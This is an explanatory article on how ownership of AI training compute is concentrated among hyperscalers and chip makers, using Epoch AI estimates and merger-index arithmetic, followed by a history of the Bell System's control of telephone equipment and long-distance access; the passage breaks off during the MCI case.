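# Compute concentration and corporate capture: what the history of infrastructure monopolies suggests about access to training compute

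## What are training compute, infrastructure monopoly and corporate capture?

Training compute is the computing capacity that a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It comes from tens of thousands of specialised chips running in large data centres, and most organisations that train models rent those chips from another company. Governments have begun to use this dependence on chips to regulate AI, for example by controlling who may buy them. Critics of the technology industry argue that a small group of companies owns machinery that everyone else needs, and can therefore decide who develops AI, what researchers study and what rules governments write. Earlier generations complained similarly about the owners of telephone lines, oil pipelines, railways and electricity grids, and courts and legislatures tried several remedies.

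### Training compute and the chain that supplies it

"Compute" is a loose word. Vipra and Myers West, in *Computational Power and AI*, a primer from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, point out that it can mean the number of calculations a task needs, the chips that perform them, or the whole stack of chips, software, servers, cabling and cooling. Training compute is a quantity. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and they estimate it with a simple product:

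training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

The model Grok 4 had the largest training run in a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a listed speed of 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. If it achieves 30% of this in practice, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assumed in a cost estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a run of Grok 4's size would occupy 200,000 H100s for a little over three months. A developer with fewer chips could train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense. A nine-month run of this size would still need roughly 70,000 chips.

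Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this by comparing listed speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than arithmetic with more bits. Amazon's Trainium2 is listed at 1,299 trillion of these operations a second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

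Training sets a model's internal numbers in a single enormous computation. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and a few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy. But popular models answer so many requests that inference already took up most AI computing capacity in 2024, as Sastry and colleagues reported. The distinction between training and inference has since become less useful, because developers now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or by sampling many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That is a serious problem for a law that regulates models by their training compute. It does less to weaken the concern about ownership, because heavy inference runs in the same kind of data centre as training.

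Training compute in the strict sense also leaves out most of the compute used to develop a model. Before the final run, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. These figures are rough, since they cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but the estimated share is a minority in each case. A newcomer with only enough money for one large training run therefore could not afford to develop models the way OpenAI does.

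The capacity reaches a developer through a chain of four stages:

- **Chip design.** Nvidia is the main designer. Google and Amazon also design AI chips of their own.
- **Fabrication.** The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.
- **Data centres.** Their owners install the chips and supply power, cooling and fast networks. The largest owners are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle.
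- **Cloud rental.** Many of these owners let out capacity by the hour or under contracts of several years.

AI developers can use compute they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the most capable level of their time, but Epoch AI finds that their cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity the two companies use.

### The vocabulary of monopoly and capture

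A bottleneck, which competition lawyers call an essential facility, is a facility that competitors need and cannot feasibly duplicate. For example, the only railway bridge into a city is a bottleneck for every railway company that wants to serve it.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. In a town of 1,000 houses where laying water mains costs £1 million and each connection adds £100, one company can serve everyone for £1.1 million. Two companies, each with its own mains and half the houses, would spend £2.1 million in total. Economists write the condition as C(a + b) < C(a) + C(b), where C is the cost of supplying a given quantity.

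A patent or a shortage can create a bottleneck even where there is no natural monopoly. In early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders of computing capacity. A shortage calls for a different remedy than a natural monopoly such as a town's water supply, because new factories can end a shortage, while a second set of water mains would always be wasteful.

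Vertical integration means that one company owns both an input and a business that uses it. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains models at its subsidiary Google DeepMind. It also rents capacity to Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind. A supplier in that position may be tempted to use its control over the input to shut out or weaken rivals who need it, a practice called foreclosure.

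Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator persistently serves the interest of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. An example would be a licensing board, created to protect air passengers, that rejects every new airline because the existing ones object. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his view that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The same article lists conditions that make capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows much more than its regulator, and resources in few hands. AI meets all of them. A single rule that favours a company is not enough to show capture, because the favouritism must be persistent. It must also harm the public, and a rule that suits large companies may still be a good one.

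Corporate capture is broader than regulatory capture. It means company control over any activity that is meant to be independent, such as research, evaluation or rule-making, so it need not involve a regulator. For example, a university laboratory might drop a critical study of a company's model for fear of losing the free cloud credits the company provides.

### Why compute looks governable

The case for regulating AI through its hardware owes much to Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. They argue first that compute matters. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by spending more on larger clusters, because larger runs reliably produced better models.

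Their second argument is that society can control compute if it chooses to, because of four properties:

Compute is detectable because a cluster for frontier training fills buildings the size of football fields, draws tens of megawatts and needs permits. Outsiders can also estimate its size. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. To learn what the chips inside are computing, though, a regulator needs the owner's records or some form of technical monitoring.

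Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold once they are published, since anyone can copy a file. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

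Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. A rule that binds Nvidia, TSMC or ASML affects almost every advanced AI chip, and competitors cannot appear quickly because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI on the same properties, and only compute scored high on all of them.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
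|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings describe 2024, and some of them could fall. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any fixed level of capability, so last year's frontier model becomes easier to train undetected. The paper that gives the ratings argues that the most capable models will still need the largest clusters for as long as increasing scale keeps improving performance. Monitoring may also become harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that training and inference currently leave different traces in a data centre, but that the difference may fade as the two become more alike.

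A government can restrict access to compute or widen it. The United States began restricting access in October 2022, when it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Governments can widen access through public compute, which is capacity that a government owns or pays for and allocates for public purposes. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) counts the American National AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers among such schemes. Sastry and colleagues warn that if a government widens access by buying researchers credits from the big cloud companies, it may strengthen the companies whose dominance prompted the scheme.

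A more basic difficulty is that the four properties do not give control of compute to governments alone. Because chips are excludable, their owners can also deny others access, long before any official gets involved. Sastry and colleagues themselves list regulatory capture among the risks of their approach, because corporations may try to use greater state control of compute for their own ends.

### The claim in three links

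The claim that owners of compute control AI comes in stronger and weaker forms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes infrastructure as a "gatekeeping layer" that determines what can be built, by whom and under what conditions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes an argument that even AI research labs depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google both to train their systems and to sell them. The claim has three parts: ownership of compute is concentrated, owners can deny access or attach conditions to it, and those conditions give owners control over development, research or rules. The conclusion follows only if all three are true, and each needs its own evidence.

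Ownership of compute is concentrated if a few companies hold most of the capacity at some stage of the supply chain and keep it for years, even though high profits attract rivals. New suppliers quickly gaining market share would count against this. The stage has to be specified, because a near-monopoly in chip design can coexist with strong competition among data centres. Who uses compute is weak evidence of whether its ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading frontier developers were not using most of the world's AI compute, which limits claims about their dominance but doesn't show who owns the rest.

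A supplier's power over access to compute is clearest when it refuses a customer, or imposes a restrictive contract, and the customer has nowhere else to go. But a powerful supplier may never need to do either, so the customer's alternatives are better evidence of that power than the presence or lack of disputes. By 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic had added CoreWeave and SpaceX to Amazon and Google. It is harder for one supplier to impose terms on a developer that has several, at least while the others have spare capacity.

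This link would also weaken if someone trained a frontier-level model on a network of consumer hardware instead of in a central data centre. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes splitting training into pieces that fit on such hardware, so that small actors could train capable models together. Imitation could weaken the link too, because followers who learn from the leaders which ideas work can skip much of the costly experimentation, as Denain and Wu observe.

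Control is the hardest link to establish, because it requires showing that dependence on compute changed what someone did, such as which product they released, which line of research they dropped or which rule they wrote. Customers who openly compete with their supplier and keep their supply are evidence against control.

Exclusion from compute can also look like control. Such influence may matter a great deal, but it is weaker than the power to set conditions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. This loss of scrutiny can happen without any company giving an instruction. So can what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which research ideas win because they suit the available chips. Vipra and Myers West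 add a motive, arguing that cloud companies want AI to stay large-scale because they have already paid for the machines.

Sastry and colleagues remarked in a 2024 footnote that compute providers did not seem to be using their position for political or ideological purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future". Several of them worked at OpenAI, a customer of those providers. Showing that compute gives a company control over rules would require specific evidence, such as a regulator softening a requirement because it relied on the company's data centres or on information that only the company had. Lobbying alone would not be enough, since large technology companies would lobby even if they owned no chips.

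## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle and all American, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. At the end of November 2026, the published series stopped at December 2025, because Epoch AI had left out the first quarter of 2026, for which the data were not final.

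### How the ownership estimate works

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the total sales of each type of chip and then divides them among the buyers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the first step, which for Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD means dividing revenue by an average price. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. If every chip had sold for $12,500, the middle of the range assumed for AMD's main model that year, that would be about 400,000 chips.

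Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each of them buys. Epoch AI divides that revenue among customers using financial analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. These percentages slightly understate these companies' shares of the chips, because large buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, they get (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies.

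Google's and Amazon's own chips are easier to assign to an owner, because until the end of 2025 the two companies rented out access to them but did not sell them. These chips explain why the hyperscalers' share of all AI compute is higher than their share of Nvidia's chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents, and the five companies owned around 60% of them, or 7.8 million. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) add about 3.7 million and Amazon's Trainium2 chips about 1.6 million. That gives a rough total of 13.1 million out of roughly 20 million worldwide, or 66%. The AMD chips that Meta, Microsoft and Oracle bought account for part of the difference between this estimate and the hyperscalers' overall share.

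Every input to this calculation is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs it many times with different plausible values and reports the median and a range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimates also change as new evidence arrives. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI has since revised the early 2024 figure by about three percentage points, which is large compared with the measured rise of eight, but both versions show the share rising.

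Some ownership is hard to assign. Outside investors own part of SpaceX's Colossus 2, for example, but Epoch AI attributes the whole data centre to SpaceX's AI business. The Chinese total leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. At the top of that range, Chinese companies would own about 13% of the world's AI compute, roughly half of Google's share.

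The hyperscalers' share may stop rising. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the top five customers including Meta made up only slightly more than half, and Nvidia said that other customers had led its growth. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of Google-designed TPUs to own itself, and Epoch AI expects it to take 10–20% of 2026 production if analysts' forecasts hold. Two years of data is not enough to tell whether the hyperscalers' share has peaked at 71% or will keep rising.

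### How concentrated is ownership?

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market with one firm scores 10,000, one with five equal firms scores 2,000, and one with many tiny firms scores close to zero. Under *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the department calls the range from 1,000 to 1,800 moderately concentrated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also reviews mergers, confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect.

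Google's 25% contributes 25² = 625 points. If the other four hyperscalers share their 46% equally, each has 11.5% and together they contribute 4 × 11.5² = 529. The total is 1,154 before counting anyone else.

Smaller owners barely change the index. The next largest is probably CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, with about 4% of the world total. If no other owner in the remaining 29% is bigger than CoreWeave, the smaller owners together add at most about 125 points. An uneven split among the four hyperscalers would also raise the index, but a division of 16%, 12%, 12% and 6% adds only about 50 points. With both adjustments, the index is still around 1,330, well inside the moderate band.

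The guidelines presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with a share above 30%. A merger of firms with shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab points. On these figures, two of the smaller hyperscalers could merge without triggering the presumption, because the index would rise by 265 points to only about 1,420 and the new company would have a 23% share. If Google bought one of them, the index would reach only about 1,730, but Google's 36.5% share would trigger the presumption.

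This comparison has a weakness, because the guidelines use shares of a market in which customers choose between suppliers, and some of the world's AI compute isn't offered to customers. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so developers could not simply rent capacity from it, and Google keeps about half of its AI compute for its own use. An index of rentable capacity alone could be higher or lower than 1,154, depending on how much each owner offers. A high index also doesn't by itself make a company's position unlawful, since the thresholds are used to screen mergers.

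Chip design is far more concentrated. A seller with 85% of a market contributes 7,225 points, four times the threshold for high concentration. Nvidia's share is close to that if the market is defined as data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip it sells for AI. SOMO, a research group that investigates multinational companies, reports that the European Commission's merger investigations put Nvidia at more than 80 to 90% of that market. When the Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in December 2024, it found that Nvidia "likely holds a dominant position" in data-centre GPUs worldwide, according to the text published by EU Reporter. In *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, the market analyst Jon Peddie gives one firm 95% of a market with 108 AI processor companies.

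GPU shares leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. When those are included and shares are measured by computing power, Nvidia's share falls to about 65% of everything sold, with Google at 19% and Amazon at around 8%. The concentration index is then about 4,600, still more than twice the threshold, so chip design is highly concentrated even under this much broader definition of the market.

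The two stages also affect each other. Epoch AI's breakdown of the four largest owners' holdings by chip manufacturer shows that Google owns the most AI compute because of its TPUs. Nvidia supports smaller cloud companies, partly by investing in them directly, so that a few powerful buyers don't come to dominate its sales. Some of the competition among data-centre owners therefore exists because it benefits Nvidia, which has a near-monopoly one stage up the supply chain.

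### Who uses the capacity?

The difference between who owns compute and who uses it is clearest at OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates compute use by five frontier developers in December 2025, covering research, training and inference. Two of the five are divisions of hyperscalers, and a third, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is part of SpaceX.

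| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
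| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company |

The quality of the evidence varies widely. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure in the table. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts.

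For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69% of them were installed and running, and allocates 46% of those to DeepMind:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

Estimating DeepMind's share involves a lot of guesswork. Google has said that around half of its AI compute served its cloud business in 2025, but not how much of either half went to DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at about a third to two-thirds, so DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

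A developer can have several suppliers and still depend heavily on one site. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 40% of Anthropic's estimated total. The user of a data centre can also change quickly while its owner stays the same. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own AI business.

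The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The five developers' share of the world total depends on how many chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million, but chips take months to reach a data centre and start work. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were operating and the five developers used 38% of them. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were operating and the share is 51%. However, a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, which are based on the chips their parent companies had bought. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half therefore looks reasonable, though not certain.

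Much of the rest powers systems that have little to do with chatbots. Meta and Google use large amounts of AI compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and developers of image, biology and robotics models probably account for much of the remainder.

This capacity is not spare, so a new developer has to outbid its current users. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

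### Could two developers end up using most of it?

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses these rates in what it calls a naive illustration. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world triples its own. Each year their share is multiplied by 4 ÷ 3, so they grow a third faster than the world:

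share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share is 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and 63% after four. It passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year.

The starting point is realistic, if slightly high, because Epoch AI puts the two companies' actual share at 15–20% at the end of 2025. The growth advantage matters more than the starting share. If they started at 15%, they would still reach 63% after five years, but if they started at 20% and grew only 10% faster than the world, they would reach 32%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, also projected that use would concentrate in the leading developers, with the largest two or three each holding 15–20%. That forecast runs to December 2027, when Epoch AI's illustration would give OpenAI and Anthropic an average of 18% each.

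If this happened, use would be far more concentrated than ownership is today. If two developers each used 40% of compute, the index for users would be at least 3,200, even if many companies owned the data centres. This might also weaken the owners' bargaining position, since a cloud company that lost one of these developers would have few customers of similar size to replace it.

This trend cannot continue indefinitely, because at these rates the two companies would need more than all the world's AI compute before the end of the sixth year. They would probably run into difficulty earlier, because some owners want to keep their chips for their own use. The half of Google's compute that does not serve its cloud business, Meta's holdings and the Chinese companies' chips make up about 28% of the world total. Unless those shares shrink or their owners rent out capacity they now use, only about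 72% is available to the two companies.

Money is the other constraint. Once the two developers have absorbed most of the available capacity, they can grow only as fast as the industry installs new chips. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and already takes up most of their operating profits. Total AI investment was on course to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks spending could double each year from that level only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

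The developers' own income could run short sooner. They pay for compute with revenue from sales and money from investors who expect those sales to keep rising. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 already implies somewhat slower growth in electrical capacity, perhaps 2.5 times a year instead of three, although newer chips do more computing per watt.

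## How did the Bell System use the telephone network to control the industry around it?

In 1974 the Bell System, the group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), provided more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States. It also had 85% of the long-distance market and 82% of the telephone equipment market, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). By comparison, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The national percentages understate Bell's position, because most households could get a line from only one company.

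The Bell System was vertically integrated. The Bell Operating Companies ran the local networks, AT&T's Long Lines department carried calls between cities, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. The local networks were the bottleneck. A rival long-distance carrier had to use them to reach its customers, and a rival manufacturer could sell a telephone only if people were allowed to connect it to the network. For decades, both kinds of rivals accused Bell of shutting them out of the market.

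### How foreclosure works

The owner of a bottleneck can shut out a rival by refusing to deal with it. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) gives the example of a group of railways that owned a key bridge across the Mississippi at St Louis and kept other railways off it until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1912. Charging a price that no rival will pay has the same effect.

The owner can also let rivals in on worse terms. The major American airlines developed the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. Before regulators intervened in 1984, smaller airlines seemed to be paying a high price for access, and their flights appeared in poor positions on the screen, where few agents looked. In *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, Hovenkamp groups discriminatory terms with outright refusal. Discriminatory terms are harder to prove, because a late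 installation may be deliberate obstruction or an ordinary mistake.

A network owner can carry out a margin squeeze by setting two prices, without refusing or delaying access. Suppose the owner sells access to rivals and a finished service, such as a long-distance call, to the public. Access costs the owner 2 to provide, and rivals pay 3 for it. Every seller spends another 1 on its own lines, billing and staff. The owner sells the finished service for 3.8, so rivals cannot charge more.

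| | Network owner | Equally efficient rival |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the network | 2 | 3 |
| Other costs | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost | 3 | 4 |
| Final price | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Profit per customer | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The rival loses money although it does its part of the work as cheaply as the owner does. Regulators sometimes test for a squeeze by subtracting the owner's other costs from its final price:

highest acceptable access price = 3.8 − 1 = 2.8

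At an access price of 3, a rival survives only if it can do its own part for 0.8 or less, at least 20% below the owner's cost.

The squeeze also costs the owner money. The owner earns 3 − 2 = 1 from selling access when a rival serves a customer, but only 0.8 when it takes that customer for itself.

### Why would a monopolist exclude anyone?

Economists of the Chicago School, who were sceptical of much antitrust enforcement, argued from the 1950s onward that a monopolist can take its profit only once. Suppose customers will pay at most 3.8. The owner can earn the same 0.8 of profit by driving out its rivals or by charging them 2.8 for access. If the rivals then cut their other costs from 1 to 0.7, the owner can raise the access price to 3.1 and earn 1.1. On this argument, the owner benefits from efficient rivals and would lose money by excluding them.

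Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, illustrate the same logic with a games console. Customers would pay $100 for the console if many companies made games for it, but only $70 if the console maker monopolised the games. If the monopoly earned $20 per customer, the company would still be $10 per customer worse off. Because of this argument, American courts came to presume that most vertical integration is harmless.

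But it depends on the owner being free to set the price of the bottleneck, and Bell was not. William Baxter, the Stanford law professor who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division when the last major case against AT&T came to trial, thought price regulation gave the owner a motive to exclude rivals. Suppose a regulator caps the access price at 2.2. If rivals can buy access, competition pushes the final price down to about 3.2, and the owner earns 0.2 per customer. If the owner can keep rivals out and nobody regulates the final price, it can charge 3.8 and earn 0.8. Because the cap prevents the owner from taking that profit at the bottleneck, it has a reason to monopolise the next market and take the profit there.

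When regulators set prices to cover a company's costs, they create a related incentive to inflate those costs. If Western Electric overcharged a Bell local company by $10 for equipment, the regulator might count the $10 as a legitimate cost and let the local company recover it from subscribers, while Western Electric kept the money. This works only if the local company doesn't buy from a cheaper manufacturer.

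Baxter called his theory the Bell Doctrine. Joskow and Noll, in *The Bell Doctrine*, note that it may no longer apply where governments have stopped regulating the bottleneck or changed how they set its price, or where new technology has opened it to competition. This limits how far the telephone case applies to compute. No American regulator sets the price of renting AI chips, so a claim that a cloud company has a motive to exclude rivals would need a basis other than Baxter's theory.

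Farrell and Weiser describe several other motives that don't require regulation. An owner may want to protect the bottleneck itself. If no independent company sells the neighbouring product, a challenger has to enter both markets at once, which costs more and takes longer. The neighbouring product may also become a substitute for the bottleneck. Microsoft feared that Netscape's web browser, which ran on Windows, would eventually make the choice of operating system unimportant. Exclusion may also help the owner charge some customers more than others, as when a cable company blocks streaming video because it sells premium channels at a high markup.

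Even for Bell, the regulatory explanation is incomplete. Regulators controlled AT&T's long-distance prices as well as its local ones, so the company was not just shifting profit from a regulated market to an unregulated one. Farrell and Weiser suggest that some equipment sales escaped regulation, that the regulation was imperfect, or that AT&T wanted to delay innovations that would make its existing plant obsolete. Watzinger and Schnitzer also call Bell's incentive to exclude debatable, because competent regulators should have prevented it. Theory therefore cannot settle whether Bell foreclosed its rivals, so the question has to be answered by looking at what the company did.

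### Control over what customers could plug in

AT&T kept control of the bottleneck under its first major agreement with the government. In December 1913, under threat of antitrust action, its vice-president Nathan Kingsbury sent the Attorney General a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies without government approval, and connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines.

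Congress soon made acquisitions easier again. Where two telephone companies served the same town, a subscriber to one often could not call a subscriber to the other, and many legislators had come to see competition as a nuisance. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated telephones, approved them. About 1,600 independent companies still existed in the early 1980s, but each served its own territory.

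Bell extended its control from the lines to the devices connected to them. Telephone companies filed tariffs, which are official schedules of prices and conditions, with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Under these tariffs a customer could not attach any device "not furnished by the telephone company", and the company could cut off anyone who did. AT&T justified the ban by arguing that outside equipment might harm the network.

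The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. The telephone companies told shops and customers that the device broke the rules, and some distributors stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC held hearings in 1950 and heard final arguments in November 1951, then took another four years to reject the complaint. It accepted that the cup did no physical damage to the telephone companies' facilities, but concluded that it was "deleterious to the telephone system" because a user who pressed it to the face for privacy sounded fainter and less clear.

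A federal appeals court overturned this in 1956. Judge David Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, observed that AT&T did not object to callers cupping a hand over the mouthpiece, which muffled a conversation just as badly, and that only the two people on the call would notice. The court held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Bazelon also criticised the procedure, which let a telephone company sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it but made competitors wait for the FCC's permission, so delays at the FCC benefited Bell.

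The ruling changed little at first. The FCC ordered AT&T to permit any harmless device, but its new tariff of 1957 still banned equipment that connected the telephone network to another system. The FCC let the tariff take effect and kept citing the ban when people asked about it.

The inventor Thomas Carter challenged the new tariff. His company began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It was a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed the conversation to a two-way radio, so someone in an office could connect a telephone caller to a worker in a vehicle. AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it had absolute control over every part. It also said that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

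The FCC rejected both arguments in June 1968, nearly twenty years after Hush-A-Phone's complaint. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, wrote that the tariff was unreasonable because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones, and discriminatory because Bell allowed its own connecting equipment. Telephone companies could publish technical standards, and a supplier whose product no longer met them would have to change it. The FCC struck down the ban and declared that it had been unlawful from the start.

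AT&T replaced the ban with a requirement that customers connect their own equipment through a protective device from the telephone company. The requirement had some technical support, including from a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, and AT&T's chairman, H. I. Romnes, had said in 1967 that the network could accept many kinds of terminals behind a suitable buffer. The way AT&T applied the requirement is harder to defend. Judge Harold Greene (1983), in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, described evidence that Bell required protective devices for equipment that almost certainly could do no harm, supplied them late, and made them needlessly elaborate and expensive. AT&T did not require the devices for identical equipment that it supplied itself. An internal AT&T report, quoted by a federal appeals court in 1983, called the requirement redundant and an artificial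 barrier to customers who wanted to buy their own equipment.

The FCC eventually replaced the protective devices with a certification system, under which equipment had to meet a standard before anyone could connect it. The change was close to a natural experiment in whether the devices were needed. The network kept working normally, and AT&T could not prove at trial that ending the old requirement had caused any harm. Some control over outside equipment was reasonable, but AT&T didn't need to be the one exercising it.

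### The refusal to connect MCI

The dispute over long-distance calls began in 1963, when a small company called Microwave Communications, later MCI, asked the FCC for permission to run a private telephone service between Chicago and St Louis. Radio towers would carry calls between the cities, but MCI needed Bell's telephone wires to connect its terminals to customers' offices. The FCC approved the service in 1969 over AT&T's opposition. In 1971, after AT&T agreed to negotiate connections, the FCC opened the broader market for specialised business lines.

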